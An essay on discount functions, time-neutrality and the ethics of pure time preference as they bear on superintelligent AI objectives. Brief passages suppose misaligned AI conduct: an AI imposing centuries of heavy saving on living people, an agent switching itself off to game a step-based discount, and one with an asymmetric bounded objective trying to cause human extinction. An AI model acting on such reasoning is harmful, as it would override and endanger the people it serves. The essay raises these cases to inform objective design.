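# Temporal discounting and time-neutral utility in superintelligent agents

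## Ways an agent can weigh the future

Temporal discounting means giving less weight to a benefit or a harm because it comes later. A saver who takes £100 today over £110 next year may be discounting, and so may a government that puts off building a sea wall. The Scottish economist John Rae made choice over time a separate subject of study in 1834. Computer scientists later adopted the economists' mathematics for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards.

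The same choice arises for a superintelligent agent, an AI that pursues some objective and is far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Its weighting of the future matters more than a weaker agent's. A chess program that can search only five moves ahead plays the same moves whatever weight its designers give to the position after fifty, because it cannot calculate which current move would improve that position. Most people are similarly unable to tell how their choices will affect the year 2400. If an agent could foresee and steer consequences that far ahead, its weights would affect its choices, and a small difference in them could lead to quite different plans.

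### The discounted sum

The usual model cuts time into steps. At each step the outcome satisfies the agent's objective to some degree, and a number, the utility *u*, records the degree. To compare plans, the agent multiplies the utility of every future step by a weight and adds up the products:

U(t) = D(0)·u(t) + D(1)·u(t + 1) + D(2)·u(t + 2) + …

Here *t* is the present step, and the discount function D gives the weight D(k) on utility that arrives *k* steps from now. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected value of the sum, which is its probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes.

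The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a version of this formula in 1937, with D(k) = 1/(1 + ρ)^k. Here ρ is the pure rate of time preference, the yearly rate at which utility counts for less merely because it comes later. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts that Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise any such sum. Economists still adopted the model almost at once, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

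The formula adds up utility step by step, so it assumes that the pattern of utility over time doesn't matter in itself. It ranks a steady life and one with large ups and downs equally if their weighted totals are the same. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of plans, so authors usually set D(0) = 1.

### The main discount functions

Most of the formulas below follow *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which calls the sliding window a "constant horizon" and the fixed end date a "fixed lifetime".

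| Form | Weight on utility k steps ahead |
|---|---|
| Exponential | D(k) = γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1 |
| Hyperbolic | D(k) = 1/(1 + κk), with κ above 0 |
| Fixed end date T | D(k) = 1 if t + k ≤ T, otherwise 0 |
| Sliding window of H steps | D(k) = 1 if k < H, otherwise 0 |
| Myopic, one step | D(0) = 1, all other weights 0 |
| Myopic, one episode | D(k) = 1 if step t + k belongs to the current episode, otherwise 0 |
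| No discounting | D(k) = 1 for every k |

Exponential discounting (called geometric when time runs in steps) reduces the weight on future utility by the same fraction for each step of delay. Its single parameter is the discount factor, gamma (γ). When a step lasts a year, gamma equals 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the pure annual discount rate, so a rate of 5% gives a gamma of about 0.952.

Under hyperbolic discounting, each further step of delay removes a smaller fraction of the weight. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives the example of κ = 1, where the first step halves the weight and the tenth multiplies it by 10/11, a loss of about 9%. Such an agent strongly prefers a reward today to the same reward tomorrow, but hardly cares whether it comes on day 1,000 or day 1,001. The weights also fall so slowly that their sum grows without limit. Lattimore and Hutter therefore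 suggest raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1, which keeps the sum finite.

A fixed end date and a sliding window can cover the same period when an agent starts, but they diverge as time passes. If two agents start in 2030 and look ten years ahead, the one with the fixed end date has about a year left to care about in 2039 and nothing after 2040. The one with the sliding window still looks ten years ahead in 2039, and will do so in 2139. A sliding window or hyperbolic discounting can also lead an agent to abandon its earlier plan merely because time has passed, which exponential discounting and a fixed end date never do. One-step myopia is a sliding window with H = 1. Myopia about a single episode, where an episode is one task or one conversation, works like a fixed end date that resets when each new episode begins.

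The weights may also depend on the agent's age. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) studied power discounting, which gives the reward at step *n* of the agent's life a weight of n^−α, with α above 1. How far ahead such an agent looks grows in proportion to its age, and nobody has to pick a timescale for it in advance. Hutter saw a rough parallel in humans, who seldom plan for more years than they have already lived.

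### Time-neutrality

A time-neutral agent has a pure rate of time preference of zero. More exactly, an agent is time-neutral if it is indifferent between any two utility streams that are permutations of each other, meaning that they contain the same numbers in a different order. For example, it is indifferent between (1, 0, 3, 4), which gives it 1 unit of utility at the first step and nothing at the second, and (0, 3, 4, 1).

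If an agent is indifferent between a utility stream and any rearrangement of it, its discounted sum must give every step t the same weight D(t). A stream with one unit of utility at step 3 and nothing elsewhere is a rearrangement of a stream with one unit at step 300 and nothing elsewhere. Indifference between them requires D(3) = D(300), and the same argument works for any other pair of steps.

A time-neutral agent values both example streams at 8. With a gamma of 0.9, the first is worth about 6.35 and the second about 6.67, because the second delivers its large utilities sooner. Below a gamma of one third, the agent prefers the first stream because it delivers one unit immediately. A one-step myopic agent also prefers the first stream, since it compares only the immediate utilities, 1 and 0. An agent with a fixed end date passes the permutation test for dates before the end but fails it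 when a rearrangement moves utility across that date.

The test comes from the ethics of generations. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond required that swapping the utilities of any two generations leave a stream exactly as good as before. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) traces this axiom back to Frank Ramsey. Repeated swaps can produce any rearrangement of finitely many dates. Economists also call this permutation condition "Patience". *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) uses that name and cautions that no ordinary set of weights with a finite sum can treat all periods of an endless future alike.

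### Why a time-neutral agent may still hurry

The permutation test rearranges utilities that are already fixed. In practice, an agent chooses between actions, and delaying an action usually changes the utility it yields. Frederick and colleagues therefore distinguish time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from time preference, which is the preference for utility now over utility later. Three of the reasons other than time preference matter most here.

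A time-neutral agent may still prefer an earlier reward because a later one might never arrive. Suppose the agent can have 100 units of utility today or 103 in ten years, with a 1% chance each year that something cancels the later offer. The offer has a probability of about 0.90 of surviving all ten years, so waiting is worth about 93 units, and the agent takes the 100. Without the risk of cancellation, it would wait. Rae described the same effect in people in 1834, writing that those in safe occupations and healthy countries are frugal while sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts.

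A constant hazard and a constant pure rate can produce identical choices. Lattimore and Hutter note that one can justify exponential discounting by supposing that the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens after its death. But the choices differ once the agent can reduce the hazard. If the later offer were the only one, the time-neutral agent would give up nearly 10 units of utility to make it certain. An agent with a pure rate of 1% and a safe offer has no reason to make such a sacrifice, because its discount is part of its objective. This difference is large for a very capable agent, which might be able to remove many of the risks that make people hurry.

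A time-neutral agent can also have reason to want resources early because they can grow and because some opportunities close. If resources grow by 5% a year, 100 units today become about 163 in ten years, so the agent prefers them to 150 units delivered at the end of the decade. If a solar plant will run until a set date, building it a year sooner produces an extra year of power. Although growth is a reason to acquire resources early, it is often also a reason to delay using them, so the agent may leave its 100 units invested for as long as they keep growing.

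The remaining reason is diminishing returns, where each further unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. If an agent's utility is the square root of the resources it uses in a year, and it expects to use 100 units this year and 400 in some later year, one more unit would add about 0.05 to its utility this year but about 0.025 in the later year. The agent therefore prefers the extra unit now, although it weighs utility in both years equally. This reason disappears if utility is linear, meaning that it rises in proportion to resources.

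Public economists use the Ramsey rule to combine several of these considerations into one discount rate. HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* treats pure time preference as only one component of that rate. Combining the components is convenient for appraising a railway, but it makes them hard to infer from behaviour. Experimenters often measure patience by offering people a choice between money sooner and more money later. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review of that research, concludes that these choices partly reflect factors other than time preference. Similarly, an observer who saw an AI act quickly could infer little about its pure rate of time preference without knowing what risks, growth and returns it expected.

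The discount factor in an AI's training code does not necessarily express a time preference. Moghimi and colleagues list several uses for this factor, gamma, in reinforcement learning. It can encode a time preference, represent the chance that the task ends at an unknown moment, and reduce the effect of errors and noise in estimates of distant rewards, which makes learning more stable. An engineer who sets gamma to 0.99 just to stabilize learning has taken no position on what later rewards are worth. Designers can also leave all the discount weights at 1 and include risk and delay in the agent's model of the world. The philosopher Greaves observes in *Discounting for climate change* that writing a discount factor into a formula does not commit anyone to discounting, since the factor could equal 1 at every date.

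### The effective horizon

An exponential discounter has no sharp cut-off, because its weights never reach zero. Its effective horizon, roughly how far ahead outcomes still matter, is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 1 divided by the yearly discount rate when measured in years. The formula 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so the agent values one unit of utility per step forever as much as 1/(1 − γ) units now.

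Definitions of the effective horizon vary. Hutter ends it where half of the remaining weight is used up, while *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) leaves the share of weight beyond the horizon adjustable. For a gamma of 0.95, the formula 1/(1 − γ) gives 20 steps, which hold about 64% of the total weight. The first 14 steps hold about half of the weight, and the first 90 hold about 99%.

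An outcome beyond an agent's effective horizon can still determine what the agent does if the reward is large enough. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated agent a choice between a reward of 4 at every step and a reward of 1,000 for waiting six steps. With a gamma of 0.4 or less, the agent always took the small reward and collected 792 in 200 steps. At 0.6 or more it always waited and collected 33,000, and at 0.5 its choices varied. The agent planned by sampling possible futures, so the exact turning point depends partly on that method. At 0.6 the effective horizon is only two and a half steps, yet the agent waited six for a reward 250 times as large. A short effective horizon therefore limits an agent that can imagine very large rewards less than the name suggests.

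Over centuries, small differences in the yearly pure rate lead to very large differences in the weight given to future utility. The table shows the weight left on one unit of utility at each rate.

| Pure rate | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.0076 | 6.5 × 10⁻²² | 20 years |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.000048 | 100 years |
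| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1,000 years |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The four agents would agree on many choices over ten years. Over a thousand years, though, the agent that discounts at 5% a year would need more than 10²¹ units to give up one unit today, the agent at 0.1% would need fewer than three, and the time-neutral agent would accept anything above one.

### Steps and calendar time

Unlike a yearly discount rate, a discount factor γ applies per step, so its effect over a given period depends on how long a step lasts, which may be a microsecond or a month. If γ is 0.99 and the agent takes one step per second, its effective horizon is 100 seconds, and utility an hour away keeps about two parts in ten quadrillion of its weight. A horizon of 100 years at the same pace is some 3.2 billion steps and requires 1 − γ to be about 3 in 10 billion.

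*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) distinguishes algorithmic time, which counts the agent's steps, from physical time. If a robot goes from 10 decisions a second to 50 and its gamma stays at 0.99, its horizon drops from 10 seconds to 2. As the steps get shorter, the horizon approaches zero. To keep the horizon constant in physical time, Tallec and colleagues raise gamma to the power of the step length, which gives the robot a new gamma of about 0.998.

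Engineers already make this correction. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) describes an AI controller for an experimental type of combustion engine. The paper fixes the physical horizon first, then sets gamma to 1 minus the step length divided by that horizon. With steps of 10 time units and a horizon of 100, gamma is 0.9. A longer horizon slows learning because more actions could have contributed to each reward. Moghimi and colleagues add that training can become severely unstable as gamma nears 1. The gamma for a century of one-second steps is so close to 1 that the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning rounds it to exactly 1. So if a future AI cares about the next century, it will probably be because of what its objective is about, much more than because of a per-step discount factor.

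How fast an agent thinks can change how far ahead it looks, depending on whether it discounts by calendar time or by its own steps. Imagine an AI with a horizon of 100 years that moves to hardware on which it thinks a thousand times faster. If it discounts by calendar time, it still looks a century ahead and has a thousand times as many steps in which to plan. If it discounts by its own steps, its horizon in the outside world falls to about five weeks, even though its objective hasn't changed. An agent that discounts by its own steps would also have a reason to switch itself off until a reward is due. A reward ten years away is hundreds of millions of steps off if the agent takes a step every second, but only one step off if it stays switched off until then.

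## The moral case for and against pure time preference

An AI's designers could choose any of the discount functions above, and they could not settle the choice by mathematics alone. Philosophers and economists have debated for well over a century, mostly with governments in mind, whether a society should give people's welfare less weight merely because those people live later. Most moral philosophers who have written on the question think it should not, while economists are more divided.

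### The argument from impartiality

The case for a zero pure rate rests on three premises:

1. Equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever enjoys them, unless the people differ in some morally relevant way.
2. Living earlier or later is not in itself a morally relevant difference.
3. A positive pure rate gives welfare less weight merely because it comes later.

A society that accepts all three premises must set its pure rate of time preference to zero. The third premise only restates the definition of that rate, so opponents have to reject one of the first two.

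The philosopher Henry Sidgwick put forward both premises in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He held that, from a universal point of view, the date of a person's existence cannot affect the value of their happiness. Simon Caney defends the second premise by arguing that when someone lives doesn't affect how deserving they are or how pressing their needs are. Parfit wrote in 1983 that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral." He compared time with distance. If a man shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger, he can't excuse himself by saying that the stranger was far away, and Parfit thought that a long delay before the injury would be no better an excuse.

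If that is right, widespread impatience needs some other explanation. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou had already blamed a faulty "telescopic faculty", which makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. In 1948 the economist Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity". On Ramsey's and Pigou's accounts, impatience resembles an optical error, so it is no evidence that later welfare is worth less. Ramsey did not always sound so sure. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote a passage in which he describes seeing the world in perspective, in time as well as in space. He says that the world will eventually cool and everything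 will die, but "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Parfit tried to explain why discounting can still seem sensible. Later benefits are often less certain, and later people are often richer. Both facts matter, but neither uncertainty nor wealth changes at a steady percentage a year, so a planner should count each fact only where it holds. For instance, predictions about the distant future are more likely to be wrong, but if a prediction of a hundred deaths turns out to be right, those deaths are as bad as any others.

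Compounding can make a positive rate discount future people heavily. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated in 2008 that, at 5% a year, sparing one person torture today would justify the torture of 168 people a century later. (He cut the weight by 5% each year. Dividing by 1.05 instead, as in the table above, gives 131.) After 4,490 years, one person today outweighs a googol, which is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. He also calculated that someone in 1600 with the same rate would have let more than a billion people burn in 2008 to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake. Few people alive in 2008 would agree that they counted for so little. The objection is weaker at lower rates, since at 0.1% one person today outweighs only about 1.1 people a century from now.

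### The Ramsey rule

Governments rarely discount welfare directly. They discount money or consumption, and the Ramsey rule connects that rate to the pure rate.

Suppose a society gives up one unit of consumption this year and invests it at a return of r. Next year it can consume 1 + r extra units. The society divides next year's utility by 1 + δ, where δ is its pure rate of time preference (the ρ of the previous section). If consumption has grown by a fraction g, diminishing returns reduce the utility of each extra unit by a fraction of roughly ηg, where η, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as consumption rises. With η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of one more unit, and with η = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter.

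On the best plan, the society can gain nothing by moving a unit from one year to the other. So the extra utility next year must equal the utility given up now:

(1 + r)(1 − ηg)/(1 + δ) = 1

For small rates this simplifies to the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

A public project is worthwhile if its rate of return exceeds the right-hand side of the rule. Ramsey's paper does not contain the rule in this form. His equation gives the rate, r − δ, at which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls over time, and later economists rewrote the equation in terms of growth.

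Its best-known use is in a dispute over climate change. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, reports that Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% and William Nordhaus at 1.5%. Stern's figure stands for the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct, so it does not express any pure time preference in the sense used here. Nordhaus chose his values to match investors' actual returns. Their overall discount rates were 1.4% and 4.5%. The difference in δ explains a little under half of this gap, and the growth term, ηg, explains the rest. At Stern's rate, a government should spend up to about £250,000 today to prevent £1 million of damage in a hundred years, and at Nordhaus's about £12,000.

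Nordhaus accused Stern of relying on a "British utilitarian tradition". Mogensen answers that hostility to utilitarianism has not led philosophers to accept discounting. John Rawls, perhaps the most prominent twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, also found no grounds for pure time preference.

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 academics who had published on social discounting. Zero was the most common recommendation for the pure rate, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. This does not fit the UN climate panel's 2014 claim that experts broadly agree on a rate of zero or close to it. Respondents agreed more on the overall rate. Some 92% would have been comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. A later study extended the comparison to philosophers, and its main finding is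 its title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

Experts can agree on an overall discount rate while disagreeing about the pure rate and η, and such agreement may not hold if growth changes. If consumption grows by 2% a year, a zero pure rate with η = 1 gives an overall rate of 2%, and so does a pure rate of 1% with η = 0.5. If growth stopped, the first pair would give zero and the second 1%. An AI that faced very different growth from today's could not rely on experts' agreement about the overall rate, because it would need to know the pure rate and η behind each expert's figure.

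### People's preferences and democratic authority

Nordhaus's method reflects the view that a government should weigh the present against the future as its citizens do, which they show by their saving and borrowing. On this view, a government that applies a lower discount rate than theirs overrides them in favour of its own ethics. Beard and Kaczmarek find a similar idea in Ramsey, although he thought discounting indefensible. The long-run interest rate in his model depends on the "marginal saver", someone who neither saves nor borrows at that rate except to provide for old age. Anyone who plans for a real society must therefore take that person's impatience into account, whether or not it is defensible.

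But people save mostly for themselves and their families. A woman who spends freely at forty and goes short at seventy harms herself, whereas a generation that depletes the soil harms the people who come after it. How people feel about their own old age therefore does not settle whether they may harm later generations.

People's choices also don't reveal a single rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults' discount rates averaged about 33% a year, while macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. A benefit ten years away gets more than ten times as much weight at 5% as at 33%, so a government that wanted to defer to its citizens would still have to decide which evidence to use. Choices over money also reflect risk and other considerations besides time preference, as the previous section explained.

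According to the democratic argument for pure time preference, a government should care less about the distant future if most of its voters do. Cowen and Parfit reply that this confuses whether a government may overrule its voters with whether the voters are right. Learning what the majority thinks does not tell a citizen how much weight later people deserve. People not yet born also cannot vote, although long-term decisions may affect them most. Pigou therefore wanted the state to protect future people, to some degree, from the "irrational discounting" of its citizens.

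### Special obligations to those near us in time

Mogensen argues, against Caney, that even if everyone has the same moral status, people can have reasons to favour those with whom they have a special relationship. A father, for example, may care more about his daughter than about a stranger's without thinking that the stranger's daughter matters less. The next generation are our children and the one after that our grandchildren, and the ties weaken with each generation. Mogensen calls discounting on this basis "discounting for kinship". The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a positive rate of pure time preference on related grounds, using the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that morality permits people to give their own interests extra weight.

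Parfit raised two objections to discounting for kinship. He thought special relationships make no difference when someone inflicts grave harm, so that no one may discount an injury just because the victim is a distant descendant. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would judge the case very differently if the one were the driver's child. Parfit's other objection was that kinship could not justify a constant rate, because the extra weight people owe their relatives can shrink no further than zero. Mogensen accepts that the rate would have to fall over time. A society with a falling rate may later want to change its plans, but he doubts that this is irrational, since the society's members and their loyalties change over time.

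A further difficulty is that no one alive now will be an ancestor of most future people. Mogensen responds that some decisions, such as those about climate change, belong to everyone now living. Suppose a boy and a girl are drowning, along with a stranger to everyone present. The boy's mother and the girl's father can save two of the three, but only by working together. The mother alone has no reason to prefer the girl to the stranger, and the father alone has no reason to prefer the boy, yet together they seem to have most reason to save the boy and the girl. In the same way, he suggests, the present generation as a whole may favour the next one, though each member is related to only a few of its people. He leaves open whether "the world community now" can have reasons.

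The argument supports far less discounting than economists usually practise, because nobody should count a descendant for less than an unrelated stranger alive today. At a constant 1.5% a year, a person living in 500 years would count for about 1/1,710 as much as someone alive now. Only someone who valued a relative's welfare above that of 1,710 living strangers could accept this, and Mogensen regards that much partiality towards relatives as excessive. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500, apart from any discount for the risk of extinction. A constant 1.5% rate reaches that floor after roughly 417 years. If the weight stayed there, a large enough future population could still outweigh the present one.

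Beard and Kaczmarek offer a different reason, based on equality. If later generations will be richer, it may be unfair to ask the present generation to make sacrifices for them, and Beard and Kaczmarek would express this by raising δ. Parfit objected that some future people will be badly off even if most are rich. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that their rich contemporaries should bear the main responsibility for helping them. This could be a good reason to save less, but it would disappear if the economy stopped growing, so it is not a pure time preference in the terms used here.

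### How much a zero rate would demand

Many economists reject a zero rate because of the sacrifices it seems to require. In Ramsey's example, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, and he acknowledged that his rule required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow calculated that a society without pure time preference should save at least two-thirds of its income, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Tjalling Koopmans warned against adopting an ethical principle before working out what it would require.

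One can derive the saving share in a simple economy where capital always earns the same return r and there is no other income. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives the best growth rate of consumption, g = (r − δ)/η. Capital has to grow at this rate as well, so a society with capital K saves gK a year out of an income of rK. The share it saves is therefore:

g/r = (r − δ)/(ηr)

With δ = 0 and η = 2, the society saves 50% of its income. If δ is instead 2% and r is 5%, it saves 30%. The table gives the share for other values, with r at 5%.

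| η | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1.5% | δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 70% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 65% | 47% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 49% | 35% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 15% |

With η = 1 and no discounting, the formula implies that the society should save everything every year, so nobody ever consumes anything. In the other rows, a zero discount rate gives a saving share of 1/η, whatever the return on capital. A higher return makes saving more productive, but it also makes later people richer and so less in need of help, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

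Defenders of a zero rate can reply that the table's lower rows look tolerable and that η might well be 4. But η also measures how much more a unit of resources is worth to a poor person than to a rich one alive today. Beard and Kaczmarek recount an exchange in which Stern's side used this point against Nordhaus. With η = 3, it is worth transferring money to someone with a fifth of the giver's resources even if 99% of it is lost, because each unit is worth 125 times as much to the recipient. Few people who favour a high η for the sake of the present generation support redistribution on that scale.

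The model also leaves out future wars and earthquakes, which Ramsey called the most serious omission because they could destroy what people had saved. He added that new inventions might make saving less urgent by raising productivity, or more urgent by creating new needs.

Cowen and Parfit argue instead that when people say a generation should not have to give up half its income, they mean that there is a limit to what anyone can ask of a generation, not that later welfare is worth less. A discount rate is a poor substitute for such a limit because it also applies when little sacrifice is involved. A pure rate of 2% reduces saving from 50% to 30% in the example above, but it also reduces the weight of a disaster in 500 years to about 1/20,000, even if people today could prevent it with almost no sacrifice. This seems to be the better reply, though someone still has to decide where the limit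 lies.

### From governments to an AI

No government that adopted a zero rate would save two-thirds of national income. Officials use discount rates to compare flood barriers and railway lines, and voters would remove the government long before the saving rate reached the figures in the table. So an economist can recommend a zero rate without much fear that anyone will save as much as it implies. A superintelligent AI that ran an economy to maximise the undiscounted sum of human welfare would face no such limit, and would hold back half of everyone's income for centuries if that plan best served its objective.

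Giving the AI a modest pure rate would help less than the table suggests. As Ramsey noticed, the saving share depends on the ratio of the pure rate to the return on capital, and advanced AI might make capital much more productive. If the return rose from 5% to 20%, a pure rate of 2% would lower the 50% share in the example above only to 45%, and the designers would need a rate of 8% to lower it to 30%. A rate chosen to protect present people under today's conditions could therefore stop protecting them when the AI became most capable.

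This is an argument for writing the limit on sacrifice directly into the objective. The AI might, for instance, have to keep the consumption of living people above a certain level, and weigh everyone's welfare equally once it had done so. A maximiser would probably push consumption down to that level if future people gained by it, so the designers would have to set a level they were willing to let people live at.

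The discussion so far is about an AI that cares about human welfare. The impartiality argument barely applies to an AI with other goals, because the argument is based on what people can claim from one another. If an AI wants to prove theorems and cares more about a proof next week than one in the year 2500, it does not treat anyone unfairly by having that preference.

*Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) examines whether rationality requires neutrality between dates, using the example of Garfield, who minds pain on Mondays more than equal pain on any other day. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday. According to the argument against him, a rational agent's preferences ignore arbitrary differences, and the day a pain occurs is an arbitrary difference, so his preference is irrational. Followers of David Hume reject the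 first premise. They hold that reason can correct false beliefs and badly chosen means but that basic desires need no justification, so they consider Garfield's preference odd but coherent.

Podgorski discusses people's attitudes to their own pleasures and pains, and thinks that most of the arguments on both sides have serious weaknesses. His discussion gives designers no strong reason to expect that a superintelligence would become time-neutral through reasoning. If they mistakenly gave it a 5% pure rate of time preference, it might understand every argument in this section and still keep that rate.

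An AI can also be impartial about people's welfare across time without being patient about its own future. A system that compares vaccination programmes can count a life saved in 2100 the same as a life saved in 2030, even if it has no wish to still be running in 2100.

### Copying the time preferences of the people served

Designers might hope to avoid the choice by having the AI discount people's welfare at whatever rate they use themselves. If a client would rather have a holiday this summer than a larger sum at sixty, the AI would help to arrange the holiday. This approach has some merit, because an AI much more patient than its clients might keep postponing benefits they wanted soon, while a much less patient one might spend savings they meant to keep.

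Even for people who are already alive, the results could be harsh. Ramsey considered families with different pure rates who live forever in the same economy. Eventually the patient ones reach the highest satisfaction that income can provide, and the impatient ones sink to bare subsistence. An AI that managed each client's money by the client's own rate would move clients toward these outcomes. For a client with a pure rate of 33%, a return of 5% and η = 2, the formula above implies that the AI should let consumption fall by about 14% a year, which halves it every five years. Some clients might endorse such a plan if they saw it. Many would presumably say that the AI had misread them, and that being impatient in an experiment about money did not mean they wanted to be poor at fifty.

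The AI might also copy impatience that has nothing to do with how much later welfare matters. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people discount only because they or their species might die. A selfish person with a 1% chance of dying each year, in a world with a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction, discounts at about 1.1% a year. A family line whose members are replaced when they die discounts only for the risk of extinction, at 0.1%. If the AI copied the selfish person's rate, it would give less weight to people in the next century because today's clients will be dead by then. From the point of view of those later people, that is no reason to give their welfare less weight.

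Growiec and Prettner find that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing that risk. An AI that mirrored their impatience would likewise invest less in preventing extinction as the danger grew. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this problem by discounting only for background risk that a decision cannot change, and weighing any risk it can change as one of the decision's consequences. A capable AI could probably change much of the risk that its clients take as given, so under this approach it should not copy the impatience that comes from those risks.

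People who are not yet born have no preferences for the AI to copy, so it would count their welfare only as much as living people care about them. If the AI applied the experiments' average annual discount rate of 33% to everyone's welfare, one living person would outweigh more than two trillion people a century from now.

Suppose that in 2030 a mirroring AI with a 5% rate can approve a cheap toxic waste site. The site would give each of a million living people one unit of welfare, but in 2130 it would leak and take one unit from each of 100 million people. The AI approves it, because it counts the later loss as only about 760,000 units, against a gain of one million. Adding new clients as they are born would not prevent this, because by the time the AI counted the people living near the site in 2130 in full, it would have approved the site a century earlier. If the AI instead kept the 2030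 clients' rate forever, the people of 2130 would have to live by the time preferences of the dead, even if they cared more about the people of 2180.

Mirroring people's time preferences is more defensible within a single life. An AI could follow an adult client's considered wishes about when to enjoy her own income, while giving equal weight to the welfare of different people whenever they live. Some decisions, such as one about a reservoir, affect both the client's old age and her great-grandchildren. The AI would still need to apply a zero pure rate to the effects on her great-grandchildren, or have some reason other than their date of birth to count them for less.

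## How a zero rate lets the far future outweigh the present

A zero pure rate does not by itself make an agent neglect the present. If a time-neutral agent could affect only the next ten years, it would have nothing else to weigh them against. The far future outweighs the present when four conditions hold together:

1. The agent's pure rate of time preference is zero.
2. Its utility keeps rising as it gets more resources, without any upper limit.
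3. Resources that it can use will last for a very long time.
4. Its present actions can change what becomes of those resources.

Suppose an agent can either burn its fuel this year for a million units of utility or use it for a precaution that secures one unit a year for the next billion years. A time-neutral agent values the precaution at a billion units, a thousand times as much as burning the fuel this year.

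The choice can flip if any of the conditions fails. At a pure rate of 1%, the billion-year stream is worth only about 101 units, so the agent burns the fuel. If the resources ran out after 10,000 years, the stream would be worth 10,000 units. If the precaution raised the chance of the long future by only one in 10,000, its expected value would be 100,000 units, which is still too little. People face this last problem with most of what might happen more than a few centuries from now, because they can't tell which of their actions would help, though a superintelligent agent might be able to.

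*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that values, institutions and the distribution of power might become permanent this century, especially if people hand control to AI. Present actions could then have lasting effects besides their effect on whether humanity survives, though some people think nearly all such other effects fade with time.

The effect of a limit on utility depends on whether it applies to each year or to the total. If the agent can get at most one unit in any year, burning the fuel yields one unit and taking the precaution yields a billion, so the limit makes the far future matter even more. If the total is limited to a million units, the agent reaches the limit this year by burning the fuel and has no reason to want more.

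*Beyond Existential Risk* raises a difficulty for a limit on total value. If the total covers everything of value in the universe, including any alien civilisations, one agent can change it only slightly. Over so small a range, a curve that levels off is almost a straight line, so the agent behaves much as if there were no limit. Designers could avoid this by limiting only the value that the AI itself brings about.

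The other difficulty is harder to avoid because few people would accept a limit on how bad things can get, since ten times as many tortured beings seems about ten times as bad. Suppose the value of good outcomes has a limit, which one flourishing solar system nearly reaches, but the badness of bad outcomes has none. With about 10²² star systems in reach, a chance of more than one in 10²² that someone fills them all with misery would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. An AI with that objective might therefore try to cause human extinction.

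### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain should take 10¹⁷ or fewer. Computers around all the stars could therefore run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for every second of delay.

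Readers who doubt that a computer could run a mind can use Bostrom's more cautious figure. With ten billion biological humans around each star, every second of delay still prevents more than 10¹³ lives. Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living and that their value doesn't depend on when they are lived.

Bostrom concludes that even a small increase in the chance that humanity ever settles space matters far more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can speed up or delay settlement by perhaps a few decades. An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out humanity's descendants or permanently ruin their prospects. He calculates that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 1% of a billion-year future is 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year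 delay would be worthwhile if it made settlement more likely by one in 100 million.

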